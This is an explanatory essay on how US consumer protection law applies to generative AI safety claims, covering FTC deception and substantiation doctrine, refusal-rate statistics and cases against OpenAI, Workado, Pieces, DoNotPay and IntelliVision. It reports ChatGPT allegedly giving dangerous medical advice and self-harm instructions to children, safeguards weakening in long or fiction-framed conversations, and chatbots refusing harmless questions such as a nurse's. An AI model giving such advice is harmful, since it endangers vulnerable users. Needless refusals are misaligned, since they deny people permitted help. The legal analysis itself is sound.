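# Consumer Protection Law and Safety Claims about Generative AI

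## What consumer protection law bans and who enforces it

Consumer protection law in the United States bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and lawyers apply it to AI companies much as they would to sellers of cars or painkillers. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, and the chatbot then gives a teenager dangerous medical advice. The company's statement may be deceptive if it was likely to mislead parents, and selling the chatbot may be unfair if the advice injured someone who could not reasonably avoid the harm. A company can break the law by falsely assuring people that a product is safe, even if nobody gets hurt, or by selling a product that injures people unfairly, even if it promised nothing.

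Florida has made both accusations against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing its dangers. The state alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. One of the state's examples is Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, as the ABA Journal reported in *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

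### Section 5 and its history

The federal ban is in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. When Congress passed the Act in 1914, Section 5 covered only "unfair methods of competition" and was meant to protect honest businesses from dishonest rivals. Courts still let the FTC pursue deceptive marketing, on the theory that a seller who lies takes customers from honest competitors. But the legal treatise *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* recounts that the courts wanted to see some effect on a competitor.

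A 1931 case about a safety claim showed that the FTC could not stop a company just for misleading its customers. The Raladam company sold a thyroid preparation for weight loss and advertised it as safe to take without a doctor. The FTC ordered the company to stop, but in FTC v. Raladam the Supreme Court sided with the company because the agency had not shown harm to competition or to any competitor.

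Congress closed the gap seven years later with *An Act to amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission* (1938), usually called the Wheeler-Lea Act, which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban so that the FTC could act for consumers directly. For advertisements of food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, a separate part of the Act required the FTC to consider what an advertisement left out, including facts about the consequences of using the product, so an advertisement could be false because it didn't mention a danger.

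Section 5 now covers most of the economy. The exceptions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15* include banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers, but not AI developers. The Act also limits its coverage of corporations to those that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members. OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit, so the for-profit companies under it that build and sell ChatGPT are the FTC's clearer target.

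According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, a company engages in deception if its statements, omissions or conduct would probably mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, meaning one that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that the company meant to mislead or harm anyone.

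### How an FTC case proceeds

Most cases begin out of public view. The FTC's usual tool in a consumer investigation is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request similar to a subpoena. The agency can use it to require documents, physical objects and testimony. Unlike a subpoena, it can also compel written answers to questions. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone broke the law before issuing one. A company that objects can petition the Commission, the appointed members who run the agency, to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the agency need only show that the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

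OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached this stage in the fall of 2026. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of leading AI labs and of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited an unnamed source who said the agency wanted marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. These records would help a case under either test, because marketing materials are evidence of what a company told consumers, and incident files are evidence of what its models did and how much the company knew.

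After seeking documents, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, an agency spokesperson confirmed on October 26 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Section 6(b) of the Act also lets the FTC order companies to give written answers for a general study, even when it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation. It has used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, how they evaluate and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Mufarrige (2026), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the study in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*.

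The Commission can issue a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that a company has violated or is violating the law and concludes that a proceeding would be in the public interest. Reason to believe is a judgment about the evidence so far, made before the company has had a hearing, and it requires much less than proof.

Many companies settle at this point, so the FTC never has to prove its allegations. The company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability, accepts a binding order and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The Commission normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. A consent order is weak authority on what the law requires because no judge has tested the theory behind it. Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, settled in 2024 over allegations that its service helped users produce deceptive reviews.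 In December 2025, under new leadership, the Commission set the order aside. Mufarrige said that neither of the original theories had a basis in law.

A company that contests the charges gets a trial before an administrative law judge. FTC staff must prove every element of deception or unfairness by the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. The judge issues an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the full Commission, so the same body that voted to bring the charges may also rule on them. The company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, which decides questions of law for itself but accepts the Commission's findings of fact if the evidence supports them.

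The FTC can instead sue in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. If the FTC wants a temporary injunction while its own proceeding runs, the judge considers how likely the agency is to win and weighs the interests on each side. To get a permanent injunction, the FTC must prove the violation.

The FTC has more difficulty obtaining money. The Supreme Court held unanimously in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that Section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money for consumers, and the FTC again argued for new legislation before the Senate in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agency can still seek redress after its own administrative order has survived any appeal, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Civil penalties mostly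 require an earlier order or a specific rule, so a developer that makes its first false safety claim with neither in place will generally be ordered to stop but not fined.

### State attorneys general and private plaintiffs

Every state has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can enforce without the FTC's permission. Florida's suit relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and adds claims such as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General expressly disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in state court. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. A group of other state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on October 14, the day the FTC sent its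 demands.

Private people cannot sue under Section 5. Judge Leventhal (1973) wrote the leading opinion in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers Corporation*, a case consumers had brought over advertising for the painkiller Excedrin. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that Congress had given enforcement to an expert agency that could weigh the public interest in each case, and that private suits would upset that arrangement. In *Freedman v. Meldy's, Inc* (1984), a federal district court in Pennsylvania surveyed the case law and cited two other federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, that had also ruled against private suits. It cited only one court that had let consumers sue, a district court in Indiana.

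An injured family therefore has to sue under a state consumer protection statute, if it allows private suits, or under negligence or product liability law. Bloomberg Law reported that individuals were already suing OpenAI over alleged harms to children and adults when Florida filed suit.

Having several enforcers matters because the FTC's priorities change. In March 2026 Mufarrige called promoting American AI innovation a top priority and warned against condemning a technology because someone might misuse it. Seven months later the FTC was demanding safety records from two leading American AI developers, but Florida could act without waiting for the FTC to change course.

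### What a generative model is

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request, or prompt. Developers don't write its answers in advance but train it on very large amounts of data, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that set its behavior, until it predicts well what comes next. Further training, some of it with human trainers, makes the model more likely to give answers that people want and less likely to give dangerous ones. A rule against giving certain advice is therefore usually a trained tendency, sometimes supplemented by separate filters, and it can fail.

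A typical language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers. The answer also depends on the rest of the model's input, which can include the earlier conversation, files, web pages and, in ChatGPT, stored details about the user. Developers also replace their models often. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and a test of one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

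Nobody can test all the outputs of a generative AI system in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts just 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, so developers have to test a sample. If 10,000 independent test conversations produce no dangerous answers, developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and only if the test conversations resemble real ones. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

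So a careful safety claim is about how often a model produces harmful answers and under what conditions, since "safe" can hardly mean that it never does. The FTC took a similar approach to accuracy in a policy statement it proposed on July 1, 2026. According to DiResta (2026) in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, incorrect outputs do not necessarily raise a Section 5 issue by themselves, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely such outputs are.

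### Where safety claims appear

Safety claims are public statements about how safe, tested or controlled a model is, and developers make them in many places. The Florida Attorney General begins with OpenAI's web page for parents and responds, "Not so." The state also cites a LinkedIn post on how ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default, and a page where OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". It then cites a description of ChatGPT's research abilities from OpenAI's help center and Altman's remark that GPT-5 was like having a team of Ph.D.-level experts "in your pocket". These last two are claims about ability, but Florida treats them as part of the same campaign because people who believe a chatbot is an expert are more likely to act on what it tells them about their health. The state also alleges that several advertisements failed to disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

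Developers also publish more technical documents. A system card describes the tests, risks and safeguards of a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at given danger levels, such as delaying a release until stronger safeguards are ready. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

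These documents are often far more precise than an advertisement. A company can defend the word "safe" as puffery, vague praise that no reasonable consumer would take as a statement of fact. That defense is harder to make for a test score or a promise to run a certain test before release, and an investigator can use a civil investigative demand to obtain the company's internal records and check either claim against them. But a deception case depends on what was likely to mislead consumers, and a parent choosing a chatbot is much more likely to have seen the advertisement than the system card.

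## When a safety statement is deceptive

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot opens its web page for parents with "Safety is core to our mission." Further down, it describes the chatbot as "safe for teens by default" and "tested by outside experts", and says it "refuses 99% of dangerous requests". In small gray type at the bottom, it warns that the chatbot "can make mistakes". A mother reads the page and lets her 14-year-old use the chatbot, which later tells the child that a dangerous combination of medicines is harmless.

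To decide whether the company deceived her, lawyers would start with the Deception Statement, a letter the FTC (1983) sent to Congress explaining how it applies each element of deception. The letter is a policy statement, not a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it. But courts use the same elements, as Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) point out in *Comments of Free Press*. This filing by a media advocacy group quotes a 2019 appeals court decision that lists the elements.

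### What the company claimed

An express claim is one the company states directly, such as the 99% figure, and its meaning is clear from the wording. Implied claims are harder to interpret. In a case about Listerine, the FTC found that the maker had implied that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. The label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats.

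The FTC reads an advertisement as a whole, so pictures and layout count. If the company put a photograph of a teenager confiding in the chatbot late at night beside the words "safe for teens by default", parents could reasonably conclude that the chatbot is safe for a child in distress, even though the company never wrote that. When the FTC can't tell from the advertisement alone what consumers would understand, it needs outside evidence, such as a survey or expert testimony.

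A company can also deceive with a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but misleads because of what the company left out. Suppose the 99% figure comes from tests with single questions, and the company knows that the chatbot does much worse in long conversations. The figure is true of the tests, but it would mislead parents who don't know about the worse results in long conversations.

### The reasonable parent

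The FTC doesn't have to show that the page actually misled a parent, only that it was likely to. The company's good faith is no defense, because the law protects the parent's choice, and an honest mistake can misinform that choice as badly as a lie. Evidence of intent still helps the agency. If internal emails show that the company wanted parents to read "safe for teens" as a promise about self-harm, the FTC will presume that the reading is reasonable and that it matters to parents.

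A material claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most understand it correctly. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. But companies aren't liable for every misreading. The FTC's standard example is Danish pastry. A few people may think that all of it comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it isn't engaging in legal deception.

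The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), a federal appeals case on tire advertising, suggests that minority can be quite small. Firestone had called its product "The Safe Tire" and boasted of its rugged tests. It had used the best manufacturing and inspection methods known but admitted that no method could guarantee every tire was free of defects. In Firestone's own survey, 15.3% of tire buyers took the advertisement to mean that every tire was free of defects or was absolutely safe however they used it.

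The court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. It upheld an order that barred the slogan and required Firestone to disclose, whenever it made a safety claim, that safety depends on conditions such as tire pressure and load. AI developers can't promise a flawless product either. But the decision is older than the Deception Statement, so a court today might look harder at whether the 15% interpreted the advertisement reasonably.

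The FTC also adjusts its reasonable consumer standard to the audience. It would judge the page for parents by how ordinary parents would understand it. If the company showed the same words to 14-year-olds inside the app, the FTC would consider how ordinary 14-year-olds would understand them. In a 1964 toy case, it accepted that children lack the experience to suspect an advertiser of exaggerating.

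### Whether the claim matters to consumers

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety, so "safe for teens by default" qualifies on both grounds. The company can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with a survey showing that parents did not consider safety when they chose a chatbot.

A safety claim about a free chatbot can still be material, because a claim can also be material if it affects how people use a product. The FTC once issued a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters, which affected what owners did with their cars after buying them. Similarly, a parent who reads "safe for teens by default" may leave the settings alone and stop checking the conversations.

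The FTC regards materiality and consumer injury as two names for the same thing. If the mother would have chosen differently had she known the truth, the company has already injured her, even if the chatbot never gives her child bad advice. The advice about medicines is therefore evidence that the claim was false, not an element of a deception case. It would matter far more in an unfairness case.

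### The evidence a company must hold

Proving that a claim about a generative model is false can be difficult. To show that the chatbot refuses only 96% of dangerous requests, the FTC might have to run its own large test, possibly on a model the company has since replaced. The agency can more easily rely on the substantiation doctrine, which lets it ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

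The doctrine comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment. Pfizer's television commercials claimed that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on people but not whether it relieved their pain. The company relied partly on doctors' long use of the ingredients. The FTC dismissed the complaint but announced that a company breaks Section 5 if it makes a product claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. The agency reasoned that consumers would otherwise bear the risk that the product doesn't work.

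Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later recalled that it rested on unfairness and shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) also tied the rule to deception. A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has good grounds for the claim, so if it has none, it has misled people about having them. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, with words like "tests prove", must have at least that level.

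In other cases the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Most of these factors count against the company with the 99% figure. The figure is a precise safety claim that parents can't check, and if it is false, a parent might leave a suicidal child alone with the chatbot. Cost is a weak excuse, since a developer can run thousands of test prompts automatically. But an accurate figure would help parents compare chatbots, which is a reason not to require so much evidence that no company could publish one.

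Expert opinion is the hardest factor to apply because AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. The Duke note argued in 1973 that an advertiser could weigh all the factors carefully and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. This objection is even stronger for an AI developer as long as experts disagree about how to test its product.

The FTC asks for more evidence for health and safety claims because consumers can't test them themselves and may get hurt if they rely on them. The *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which FTC staff issued in 2022, calls for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". That means objective research by qualified experts, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. For health benefits, it generally means randomized trials on people.

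The guidance covers health apps but has no legal force. A general chatbot isn't obviously a health product, but a company that says its chatbot handles questions about self-harm safely is making a claim about health. Advertising lawyers have objected to the standard itself. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the FTC is trying to hold a range of ordinary products to a level of proof meant for drugs. The objection has some force for chatbots. A randomized trial could show whether teenagers are better off with a chatbot, but a large set of realistic test conversations is a better way to measure how often the chatbot refuses.

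A company with thin evidence for a claim may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by disclosing that the evidence is thin. In *American Home Products*, a 1982 case about nonprescription painkillers, a federal appeals court upheld an order covering the manufacturer's unequivocal claims of superior effectiveness or freedom from side effects. Before making such claims, the manufacturer had to either have two well-controlled clinical studies or disclose that there was a substantial question about whether the claims were true. The order rested partly on the manufacturer's past conduct, so it isn't a rule for every advertiser.

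Running the tests after publishing the claim doesn't cure the violation. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order it needs. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the agency often takes no action.

### Sorting the five statements

The five statements on the web page call for very different evidence.

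| Statement | What it probably is | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Puffery | None for a slogan; budgets, staffing and release decisions if parents take it as fact |
| "Safe for teens by default" | Testable claim with a broader implied claim | Realistic tests of teen accounts on default settings, and of how well the company identifies teens |
| "Refuses 99% of dangerous requests" | Testable claim | Refusal tests that resemble the way people really use the chatbot |
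| "Tested by outside experts" | Testable claim that implies good results | Reports showing who did the tests, on which version, and what they found |
| "Can make mistakes" | Disclaimer | None for the sentence itself; a survey of what parents understand after reading it with the other claims |

The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery. In a 1963 case about an inflatable swimming aid, it let the seller call the device "invisible" under a bathing suit because the claim was too far-fetched to pursue. But it found "unsinkable" deceptive because a swimmer might rely on that claim. "Safety is core to our mission" is closer to "invisible" because it gives a parent nothing definite to rely on.

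The slogan could still be deceptive. An opinion is actionable if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, so emails in which executives dismissed safety as a marketing theme would be damaging. The claims around the slogan matter too. One seller argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, the phrase made consumers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior. A safety slogan might have a similar effect next to a precise refusal rate.

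"Safe for teens by default" can mean only that the company has switched on protective settings for teenagers' accounts. Many parents would take it to mean that a teenager who leaves those settings on is unlikely to come to serious harm. Both readings are reasonable, so the company needs evidence for both. It should also know how often teenagers end up on adult accounts, where the default settings don't protect them.

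The claim "tested by outside experts" can be true but misleading if the experts found serious problems. The FTC's staff guidance has a similar example, a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient". Consumers would assume that the tests had proved a benefit, and the seller might need to test the drink, not just the ingredient. A chatbot company has the same problem if the experts tested an earlier model, or tested the model without the memory feature that teenagers use.

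### Testing the 99% claim

Suppose the company's evidence is a test in which the chatbot refused 1,980 of 2,000 dangerous requests, or 99%. Each request was a single typed message. The sample is large enough that, if real requests were like the test requests, the true rate would probably be between 98.5% and 99.4%. But the company's statement to parents was about dangerous requests in general, including those spread over several messages, which the test didn't cover.

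Firestone also lost over its claim that its Wide Oval tire "stops 25% quicker". In ten runs on wet, smooth concrete at 15 miles per hour, the tire stopped in an average of 53.2 feet, 29.8% less than the 75.8 feet a narrower tire needed. The FTC didn't dispute the accuracy of the test, but it found that a test on one surface couldn't support a claim about every road, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. The court also thought that a percentage naturally implied scientific testing. An expert witness for the FTC described using five surfaces and about 65 sets of tires in his own work.

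A chatbot company needs similar variety in its test prompts. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 requests were blunt, such as a demand for bomb-making instructions, and the chatbot refused them all. It refused only 80 of the other 100, which were about self-harm. The average is still 99%, but the chatbot failed one time in five on the subject that parents probably worry about most. A company that knew this and published only the average would be telling a half-truth.

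A chatbot's refusal rate also depends on the type of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests in short conversations, 95% in long ones, and 80% when users disguise the request as fiction or otherwise try to trick it. If 70% of dangerous requests in actual use come in short conversations, 20% in long ones, and 10% from users trying to trick it, the overall refusal rate is 96.3%. The chatbot would then answer nearly four times as many dangerous requests as consumers would expect from the company's 99% figure.

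Even a safeguard that really does block 99% of dangerous requests offers limited protection against a persistent teenager. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could be higher if the user learns from each refusal, or lower if the safeguard blocks every version of the same request.

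The figure also leaves out harm that doesn't begin with a dangerous request. The child in the example asked an ordinary question about medicines and got a wrong answer, so the chatbot had nothing to refuse. If a significant minority of parents read "refuses 99% of dangerous requests" as "safe 99% of the time", the company also needs evidence for the second claim, which a refusal test can't provide.

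The company could instead say that, in its own tests, its chatbot refused 99% of 2,000 single-message requests but only 80% of those about self-harm. Its evidence would support that statement.

### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer can keep a claim from being deceptive if consumers notice it, understand it, and come away with a different impression of the page because of it. It has to explain the claim, not contradict it. The FTC staff guidance gives the example of a phone app sold as an acne treatment. The seller says just below the pitch, in type of the same size and color, that the app is for entertainment only and isn't intended to treat any medical condition. The disclaimer is easy to notice, but it fails because it contradicts the claim that the app treats acne.

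Many disclosures fail because of where they appear. The FTC recognizes that consumers may read only a headline, so accurate text below it may not help. Its staff consider a disclosure avoidable if consumers must click a hyperlink to see it, and in one of their examples, a line in the terms and conditions fails to correct a false claim on a seller's website. Fine print can be enough for a minor qualification, as the FTC accepted in a case about an advertiser's survey of repair technicians, but the risk that a chatbot might give a child dangerous advice is hardly minor.

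The disclaimer "can make mistakes" would do little to protect the company, even in large type, because a parent could easily take it to mean that the chatbot gets dates or algebra wrong. Listerine's makers similarly said that the mouthwash didn't absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that the caveat didn't correct the false message. A useful warning would appear next to "safe for teens by default" and tell parents that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about self-harm or medicines, especially in long conversations. If that warning contradicts the word "safe", the company should change the claim.

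Developers have a better argument when they have promised very little. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group wary of heavy regulation, made this argument in 2026 comments to the FTC. It reviewed several chatbot providers' published terms and policies and found warnings in nearly all of them. OpenAI has said that accuracy will never reach 100%. Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms not to rely on its models' outputs without checking them independently, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for professional advice, including medical advice. ICLE argued that no reasonable consumer who had such warnings would expect perfection, and that describing Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" is probably puffery.

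ICLE's argument is strongest on AI accuracy, the subject of the proposed FTC policy it was responding to. A user who has read that answers may be wrong can't easily complain about a wrong answer. The argument is weaker for safety claims on a page for parents. A general warning about accuracy doesn't qualify a specific promise about refusals or teen settings, and ICLE itself conceded that terms of service can't always cure a deceptive statement. A parent can also be misled without expecting perfection, for example if she expects one dangerous answer in a million when the company's own tests show one in a hundred.

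ICLE also relied on competition, since users can leave a chatbot that keeps giving them bad answers. For cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, the FTC accepts a version of this argument and looks closely before bringing a deception case. Users may well notice bad restaurant recommendations and switch, but they are much less likely to notice a safeguard that fails once in a thousand conversations.

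### When a company says nothing about safety

A company that makes no safety claims is harder to hold liable for deception, but its silence can still be deceptive. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it leaves consumers with a false belief. Leaving out information that would have helped them isn't enough. The sale itself can create the false belief, because a seller who offers a product implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold. The FTC has found it misleading for a dealer to sell a late-model used car at close to list price without revealing how its previous users had treated it, because some buyers would assume that it hadn't had hard use.

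A company that sells a chatbot to teenagers as a homework helper and companion implies that the chatbot is fit for those uses. If the company knows that the chatbot often encourages self-harm, it may deceive parents by keeping quiet. Its knowledge would also help prove that the omission was material, because the FTC presumes that omitted information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need it to evaluate the product. Internal incident reports could show that the company knew this.

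The FTC may still need evidence of what parents expect. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska because its staff hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. ICLE urged similar caution with AI, since consumers' expectations of such a new product are uncertain and changing. The FTC assumed more in its July 2026 proposal on accuracy. Jindia and colleagues quote it as saying that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers, and they object that the FTC has no business deciding which answers are true. An expectation that a chatbot won't help a child commit suicide would be much easier to defend.

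Deception law gives developers a reason to disclose less about safety. Investigators can check a published refusal rate, but when a company publishes nothing, they have to prove what consumers assumed. ICLE warned that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI providers to offer consumers less information. The FTC can sometimes treat a failure to disclose as an unfair practice instead. It did so when it required insulation sellers to disclose a standard measure of performance, because buyers otherwise had no reliable way to compare products and avoid a bad choice.

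## What the cases on AI marketing claims show

The FTC has applied the deception rules to companies that sold a "robot lawyer", a detector of AI-written text, face recognition software and weapons scanners for schools. Texas has applied its own statute to a company that published an error rate for a medical tool. All of these companies settled without admitting fault, so their cases rest mostly on allegations that no court has tested.

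### A 98.3% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that judged whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, the figure came from a real test, but the test used the wrong kind of text.

Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado didn't build, train or adjust the model. It promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from Claude and GPT-4, and ran no tests of its own on that kind of text. The students had published test results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

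The FTC brought a single count, alleging that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. Under the substantiation doctrine, the agency didn't have to prove how accurate the tool was on the texts customers submitted. The final order of August 2025 required no payment, but it bars Workado from advertising the accuracy or effectiveness of its detectors without what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence.

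The case also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead in either direction. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and quotes Mufarrige saying it did "no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the model detected. If half the test samples were AI-written and both of the students' figures came from the same test, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human-written samples, whereas a coin toss would have identified about half.

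A chatbot's refusal rate has the same weakness. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests might also refuse many harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and a developer that publishes only the 99% figure hides those mistaken refusals.

### A hallucination rate for hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It claimed that its rate of "critical" hallucinations (false content presented as fact) was below 0.001% and that its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

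Reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe hallucinations before a company could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they found one, they would need to examine about 474,000 in total. At five minutes per output, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Another AI model could do the checking faster, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the measured rate would be half the true one.

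The rate also means little until the company explains what it counted. If it counted errors per summary, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If it counted errors per statement, and each summary had 50 statements, the same rate would mean about 2,700. The company has to define "severe" too. An invented drug allergy and a wrong admission date are both errors, but only the allergy is likely to change a patient's treatment.

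The September 2024 settlement addressed this ambiguity. Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on its products, as Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reported. These terms would let a hospital judge the number for itself. They also show that a state will protect professional buyers, even though they can evaluate software much better than a parent can.

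But Texas didn't establish the true rate. Attorney General Ken Paxton called the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's consumer protection statute. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement a state can accept instead of suing. It lasts five years, and Pieces said the state could rescind it after one.

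Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces paid nothing and stressed in a statement reported by Healthcare Dive that the settlement was not financial. The case is good evidence that an enforcer will treat a generative model's stated error rate as a factual claim, but it gives developers no guidance on how many outputs they have to check.

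### A robot lawyer and "zero bias"

A company can make a testable claim without giving a number. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer", which might count as puffery on its own. The FTC treated the phrase as a claim that the service worked like a human lawyer, because the advertisements also promised "ironclad" demand letters and documents tailored to each customer's situation.

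The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that the service did much less than advertised. According to the complaint, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot only a short phrase describing the incident and got back a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay's employees hadn't tested the quality of most of its legal features, and the company hadn't hired lawyers to test them. The first count alleged that DoNotPay's comparison of its service with a human lawyer was false or unsubstantiated.

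In the second count, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had made plainly false claims. The company had offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. It had also advertised features that were not available at the time.

DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed from 2021 through 2023. Techdirt pointed out that the sum was small for a company that had raised over $25 million. But the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* also bars the company for 20 years from claiming that any of its online services performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The order defines professional services broadly enough to include medical and psychological ones.

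The order binds only DoNotPay, but other developers make similar comparisons. Altman's remark about Ph.D.-level experts, which Florida cites in its suit against OpenAI, is less specific than DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claim. If OpenAI told people in its other advertising to use ChatGPT as they would a doctor, the remark would be harder to dismiss as puffery.

IntelliVision made absolute claims about its face recognition software, including "zero gender or racial bias" and anti-spoofing technology that "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint* concerns only the company's advertising, unlike the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which was about how Rite Aid used face recognition on shoppers. The complaint relies heavily on public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),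 a federal agency. The tests showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but on one of NIST's measures its algorithms weren't among the 100 best.

The company also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The same objection would apply to a developer that claimed to have run millions of safety tests after making small changes to a few thousand prompts.

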